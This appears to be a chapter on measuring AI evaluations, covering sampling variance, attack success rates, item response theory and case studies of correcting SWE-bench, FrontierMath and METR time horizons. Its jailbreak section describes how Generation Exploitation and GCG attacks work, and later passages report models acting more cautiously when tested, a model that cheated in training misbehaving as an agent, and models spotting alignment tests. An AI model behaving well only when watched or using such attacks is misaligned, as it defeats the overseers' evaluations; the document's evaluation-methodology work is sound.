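Collecting several answers to each item reduces that randomness, but with diminishing returns. If s² is the average variance between answers to the same item, v is the variance between items and K is the number of answers per item, the variance of the overall score is:

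(v + s²/K) / n

Sampling more answers per item shrinks only the second term, the variance between answers to the same item. In Miller's example, the model's chance of passing an item is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per item, two cut the standard error by 18% and four by 29%, and the reduction can never exceed 42%. To choose K, the number of answers per item, Abbas and colleagues first run 100 random items ten times each and estimate both variances. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts form 500 clusters, so they can't be treated as 5,000 independent results.

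Setting the temperature to zero also makes a model's answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it unless the team wants to study the model at that setting. For example, a model might get a yes-or-no item wrong 30% of the time in normal use. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, which is the correct one, so it passes every time and the test doesn't show the failures that users would see.

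### What an attack success rate counts

Teams also have to decide how to combine several answers into one result. Jailbreak tests usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates often measure different things.

Their main example is a 2023 study of Llama 2 that reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another called GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. The researchers collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A second model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the attack counted as a success if the judge agreed that it was harmful. GCG adds a string of characters to the request,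 which a program optimises over 500 steps. The researchers generated one answer to the final version.

A request that works one time in 100 has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. The same request to the same model could therefore have a success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on whether the evaluation counts each attempt separately or counts any success in 392 attempts.

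Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 answers at each setting for 100 harmful requests. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. In another experiment, they sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, repeating it 50 times at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

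Real attackers can try as often as they like, so success in any of 392 attempts may be the more realistic measure, which is a good reason to use it for both attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 versions from its 500 steps works. They also exempt testing that only looks for examples of dangerous behaviour, since one success is enough to show that a failure is possible.

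Even with the same number of attempts per system, a comparison is unfair if the judge makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On one system, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The correction for judge error removes this gap only if the team measures the judge's error rates separately for each system.

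The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of one jailbreak in which judging by fixed rules gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

The requests may not be harmful. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A chatbot that answers the other nine may be behaving properly, but a high success rate would still make it look unsafe.

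### When the items have changed

Teams replace test items that have leaked, contain mistakes or no longer challenge any model. The most direct way to compare scores from the old and new versions is to run both on the same models. Suppose three models fail 6%, 12% and 20% of the items in the old version and 10%, 20% and 33% in the new one. A fourth model, tested only on the new version, fails 15%. That is halfway between the first two models' scores on the new version, so it would probably have failed about 9% of the old version.

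The estimate assumes that the fourth model has roughly the same weaknesses as the other three. It is of little use for a model that fails only 2% of the new items, because none of the three was that safe. The team also has to run the three models on both the old and new items before any of them is retired.

Another method is to keep some of the old items. If 200 of the 500 stay, the team can compare the chatbots on those alone, but the paired standard error rises from 1.5 to about 2.3 points. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, also uses the items that changed. Its most common form for this purpose gives the probability that a model responds safely to an item:

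P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- **θ (theta)** is the model's level of the trait that the test measures, here safety.
- **b** is the item's difficulty, the level at which a model responds safely half the time.
- **a** is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models above that level from models below it.

For an item with b = 1 and a = 1, a model at θ = 0 responds safely 27% of the time and a model at θ = 2 does so 73% of the time. If a is 3, these rates are 5% and 95%, so one response is much stronger evidence of which model is safer.

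To connect two versions of a test, the team first estimates a and b for the old items from many models' results. It then keeps those values fixed for the shared items while it estimates a and b for the new items and θ for the new models. This puts everything on the old scale, so the team can calculate how the new chatbot would probably have done on the original 500 prompts. Without shared items or shared models, each version has its own arbitrary zero point and units, so a θ of 1.5 on one can't be compared with a θ of 1.2 on the other.

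Linking scores through shared items fails if those items have changed in difficulty. If a new model trained on them, it passes them easily, and the calculation makes the model look too safe and the new items too hard. The team should estimate the shared items again from the new results and drop any whose difficulty has shifted relative to the rest. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the method separately to six safety benchmarks. It also warns that an item's values describe how it behaved with a particular set of models and are not fixed properties of the item.

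Like OpenEval's simpler item statistics, these estimates need results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their results in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating items on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

### Putting many tests on one scale

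The same idea can link whole benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this for ability in its Capabilities Index. It treats each benchmark much like an item, with its own difficulty and slope, and estimates one level of capability for each model. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other results connect them, for example because a third model shares benchmarks with each. The index depends on abilities such as mathematics and coding rising together, so that one number describes a model reasonably well.

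Safety scores don't seem to reduce to a single factor in the same way. The closest safety counterpart, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, covers eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the results. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

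A single safety score would be misleading, as the results for refusal show. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on two tests of harmful requests. If an average covers several tests of harmful requests and only one of harmless requests, a model can raise its score by refusing almost everything.

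The three factors need more checking because they may partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers. The four benchmarks in the refusal group all use language models as judges, the two in the contextual-harm group look for particular strings of text, and the two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of scoring model. AdvBench also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it falls outside the refusal group. Rescoring all the saved answers with one judge would help settle whether the scoring methods explain some of the grouping. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their names for the factors as summaries, not established traits.

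Item response theory also allows shorter tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each factor from 25 items, with a typical error of 4.7 points for refusal strictness. That is accurate enough to rank very different models, but not to detect the 3-point improvement in the example.

Spagliardi and colleagues used θ, a level estimated with a statistical model, to separate AI models near the top of a benchmark. On one set of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their θ levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Reporting the number of failures would show much the same differences without a statistical model, because a model that scores 95.7% has 43 failures and one that scores 99.9% has one.

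### What a lower failure rate leaves open

A chatbot can fail fewer safety prompts because it has become safer or because it refuses more requests of every kind. A team can distinguish the two by also testing harmless requests and publishing the refusal rate on them alongside the failure rate on safety prompts.

The improvement may not extend to other harms. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions in a model he had trained on harmful medical advice. The overall score didn't change, but the model became much more willing to seek resources and influence that its task didn't require. He wrote new questions on that disposition and again found a clear drop, of 12 points. Reporting each kind of harm separately makes such a change visible if the test covers that harm.

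A result in English also doesn't show how a chatbot behaves in Hindi or Swahili. Spagliardi and colleagues used only the English version of SafetyBench, a multilingual test, so their item values apply only to English. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that each new language would need its own calibration and validation. Anyone who translated the items and reused the old difficulty values would be assuming that a request is equally hard to handle safely in both languages.

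Different settings can also undo an apparent improvement. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. When 75% was harmful and the model reasoned before answering, it gave safe answers to the questions about resources and influence almost as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave them 30 percentage points less often. The safety score measured with reasoning on would therefore not apply if an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

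Models may also behave differently when they aren't answering test questions. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others of a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent.

Item-level data can sometimes reveal that a model is behaving more cautiously because it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on one category or after a trigger phrase. They then checked for unlikely patterns of results, such as passing hard items but failing easy ones, which can occur even when a model's average looks normal. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this check caught at least 90% of the cases where the caution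 was selective, but only 35% of those where it applied to every item. Comparing the model's overall level of caution with its earlier results caught 84% of the cases where it applied to every item. However, these models were following a simple instruction, and one trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch. If a model had always been more careful in tests than with real users, there would also be no earlier test result that showed its usual behaviour.

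## Correcting and retiring a published evaluation

People may use a published evaluation for years, and some of them will find mistakes in it. Someone then has to fix the files, tell users what changed and decide what to do about scores from the faulty version.

### What upkeep involves

Suppose the team that wrote the 100 messages from people in distress included a crisis line's number in its rubric, and the number later changes. The judge now fails chatbots that give the new number. The team corrects the rubric and some scores rise, although no chatbot has changed. Readers can make sense of the rise only if every score comes with the version of the test that produced it, and if a change log gives the date of each correction, the items affected and the effect on each published score.

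Version numbers are most useful when readers can use them to work out which scores are comparable. A team could increase the first number when old and new scores are no longer comparable, the second when some scores change but the team has measured by how much, and the third when no score can change, as when correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions.

What the team can do about old scores depends on where the mistake was:

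| Mistake in | How to correct old scores | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis, such as an average or a fitted curve | Recalculate them | Item-level scores |
| The rubric, answer key, parser or judge | Score the saved outputs again | Saved outputs |
| The wording of an item, its tools or the harness | Run the models again | Models that are still available |
| An item that can't be repaired | Drop it from every total | Item-level scores |

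Users need a public place to report errors, and a private one for errors they can't describe without revealing held-out or dangerous material. The team should answer each report, even when it disagrees, so that the next person doesn't have to raise the same point. It should also state which person or organisation is responsible for the release and how long its funding will last. The budget has to cover staff time and model runs. It also has to cover new human labels, because a change to the rubric can make some of the reference labels wrong.

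### Eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 70 evaluations that volunteers and staff have rebuilt to run in Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute created it. It includes safety tests, such as AgentHarm, and tests of hacking, coding and mathematics. Abbas and colleagues describe the first eight months of maintaining it.

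Much of the work comes from volunteers in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer writes a plan before any code, and the manager and another volunteer review it. Volunteers then work in pairs and check each other's versions on part of the data. Automated tests run on every contribution, and people read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a human can complete the items. This also exposes broken tools, which make models look worse than they are, and loopholes that let a model score well without doing the task.

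The maintainers' main difficulties were that the original authors had left out settings, documented their methods badly or published code with bugs. Agent tests were particularly difficult because they often have few items, and an agent may fail all of them, so someone has to read the logs to find out why. Private test sets were a problem too, since each owner restricts access differently.

Maintenance is expensive because people must repeat the manual tests whenever an evaluation's code changes. Abbas and colleagues give no total cost, but their spending limit of $100 per check implies that checking all 70 evaluations once, on one model, could cost about $7,000, excluding labour. The UK AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, supported the volunteer programme. A shared collection saves each user from making the same repairs, but Abbas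 and colleagues warn that any error in it affects every user.

Eight months is too short to show what happens when the original volunteers have left or a funder loses interest. Three well-documented corrections cover longer periods. All concern tests of ability, but companies and governments also use such results to judge how dangerous a model might be.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each problem is a fault from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer has already fixed it and written tests for the fix. The model gets the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests, and its own fix has to pass all of them. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

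By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether this was due to the models' limits or to faults in the problems. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. A second team re-checked every fault the engineers reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults.

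The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a fix that worked but used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered additional work that wasn't in the description. One description included only a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests checked all three.

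The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, so the best model had little room left to improve. This assumes that the other 362 problems are sound, which the audit didn't establish. OpenAI was also likely to miss tests that are too easy to pass, because it started from problems that o3 failed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, looked at fixes that had passed. According to METR's *Notes*, the software projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

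Anyone could have done either study, because the problems, the tests and the original fixes are all public. OpenAI's reviewers could compare each description with its tests, and readers can look up the examples OpenAI names and decide whether they agree.

Because the benchmark was public, its answers also got into training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to find out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI used a second judge to check that it hadn't revealed them. Every model tested could recall at least some problems or fixes, though OpenAI doesn't say how many. Keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented all of this,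 because the software projects were public before SWE-bench existed.

Contamination also made the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified more misleading, because these tests reward memory more than programming skill. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name "get_annotation", which a model working out its own fix would have no reason to choose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software version that had introduced it.

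OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In July it withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined them and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

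The two counts aren't fully independent, because the engineers could read the software's analysis after forming their own view. Both could also be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the software hadn't flagged.

The scores suggest that something was wrong. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, but the agents found that fault in only about 30 tasks, and it was the engineers' most common choice for about 69. On the others, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required.

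OpenAI has a stake in these findings, because its own models are scored on these tests and many of the faults lowered models' scores. When tasks are public, a competitor that suspects bias can repeat the audit.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs with OpenAI's support. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch keeps them unpublished so that models can't train on them.

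In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after human review. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350, according to the website systems-analysis.ru.

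Epoch had completed the main set of 300 problems in February 2025 and the hardest 50 that June, so some errors stood for more than 15 months. During that time, if a strong model's answer differed from the official one, outsiders saw only a lower score. Only Epoch's staff, the mathematicians who wrote and vetted the problems, and anyone else with access to them could have noticed that the official answer was wrong.

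Publishing the problems might not have led to a much earlier correction, because few people can check mathematics at this level. Epoch's review relied on AI, and earlier models may not have been good enough to help. But Epoch could have invited outside mathematicians to audit a random sample in confidence. If 42% of the problems had errors, auditors who could recognise them would probably have found about eight flawed problems in a sample of 20.

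Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the corrections and that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore made little difference to readers who only wanted to know which model was best. They would have mattered more to someone who used the scores to decide whether a model had reached a worrying level of ability, because the original scores were too low. Epoch has added corrected scores for a selection of notable models.

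### METR's time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since made two revisions, one to the tasks and one to the calculation.

#### New tasks in January 2026

*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also changed 53 tasks. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. METR also moved from its own software to Inspect.

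These changes required new runs, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software around them, and some had never been near the frontier. METR had run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their provider withdrew the models.

GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR tested how much of the change came from the move to Inspect by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system, but METR concluded that the new tasks and ordinary randomness mattered more.

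For the trend since 2019, METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used new ones for the other models, which it notes on the chart. This is a reasonable compromise, although the early part of the trend is now based on different tasks from the rest.

#### The mistake in the curve

The second revision corrected an error in the calculation. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

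P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length of task that a model completes 80% of the time follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. If β is 0.5, it is 45 minutes.

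METR's code maximised 10 × (a measure of fit) − β², when it should have chosen the h and β that best fitted the results. The β² term penalised steep curves, so every curve came out too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the set, so most of them are shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve fitted to those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones, and generally shortened 80% horizons.

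METR fixed the code on 3 March by raising a value in it from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 12 hours from the figure of about 14.5 hours in Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. The original estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, so the correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed. But more data would have narrowed the interval without removing the error.

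METR could correct every model's score this time, including those of models that nobody can run any more, because it needed only the saved results. It documented the change less well. The log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page has one sentence about the fix, and the detailed explanation appeared 17 days later. METR also kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, so a reader who finds a "1.1" score for Opus 4.6 has to check the date to know which calculation produced it.

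#### What outsiders can recompute

METR publishes its analysis code and individual run results for both versions of the tasks, and outsiders have used them repeatedly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted the results with item response theory and found that four growth curves matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Korenblit, an undergraduate, then used the same repository to model errors in the human completion times. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) offers a program that repeats an alternative analysis with a single command.

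Outsiders can recompute METR's whole series from saved results, but they can't extend it to a new model on the same tasks because only 34 of the 228 tasks have public descriptions and solutions. For the other 194, they also have little way to check whether METR was right to pass or fail a particular run.

The mistaken penalty was in analysis code that outsiders could inspect, but METR doesn't say in its account who found it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* lists several unusual choices in METR's method, but not the penalty. Publishing code lets outsiders find such a mistake only if they read the relevant part.

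Even this partial openness can make scores less reliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the model was just very good at a handful of tasks about improving AI software, which would mean that a few items had an enormous influence on the result.

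### How the corrections compare

| Correction | Who found the errors | How long they stood | What happened to old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had selected the problems | 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting new ones |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, as an outside user | At least 8 months | OpenAI advised caution and withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with help from AI models | More than 15 months in some cases | Epoch rescored selected models |
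| METR's tasks | METR, through its own checks | Up to 10 months | METR re-ran 14 of 33 models and kept the old scores online |
| METR's curve | Not stated | Apparently about a year | METR recalculated them |

SWE-bench Pro is the only clear case in which an organisation that hadn't built the test found the errors, and that organisation needed the public tasks to find them. However, SWE-bench Verified had also been public for 18 months before OpenAI audited it, so openness alone doesn't lead to quick corrections. OpenAI's two audits required more than 2,200 expert reviews, with six reviewers for each of 138 problems and five for each of 286 tasks, and few outside groups could afford that.

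Broken test items become easier to find as models improve. Suppose 10 of 100 items are broken and no model can pass them. A weak model that passes 27 of the 90 sound items fails 73 items, and about one in seven of those failures comes from a broken item. A strong model that passes 81 sound items fails only 19, and more than half of those failures come from broken items. A team that re-reads every failure whenever a much stronger model is released will therefore find many of its mistakes with little reading.

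In a safety test, this method catches faulty items that fail safe answers but misses the more dangerous ones that pass unsafe answers, because nobody reads the answers that passed. METR's work with software maintainers shows how many faults can go unnoticed among passed answers. A safety team should therefore also have people read a random sample of them, even when the scores look good.

### When to retire an evaluation

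A team should write down its criteria for retirement when it publishes the test. Otherwise a company could abandon a test just as its own model starts to do badly, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was scientific. Four conditions would be good grounds for retirement:

- The share of faulty items exceeds a limit set in advance, and nobody has the money to repair them.
- Models can reproduce the items, or do much better on public items than on comparable held-out ones.
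- The judge no longer agrees well enough with people, and no replacement does.
- Nobody is responsible for the test any more.

A test of ability also loses most of its value when every strong model passes it. METR has kept its tasks but limited the claims it bases on them. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the January task set nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The shorter tasks can still show whether a small or cheap model has improved.

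A safety test that every model passes can still catch a later failure, but it becomes much less useful if models pass because they recognise it as a test. METR's researchers had AI agents compare 19 alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour, with 36 tests of ability. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A team that can't make its test more realistic should stop presenting a high score as evidence that a model is safe.

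OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro is a reason to audit a replacement before recommending it. Running the old and new tests on the same models for a while also lets readers relate the two sets of scores.

When a team retires an evaluation, it should leave the last version, its saved outputs and its change log online, with a notice that gives the date and the reason. It can also publish any harmless held-out items, since it no longer needs to keep them out of training data. Outsiders could then check those items for the first time and judge how far to trust the scores that people had relied on.
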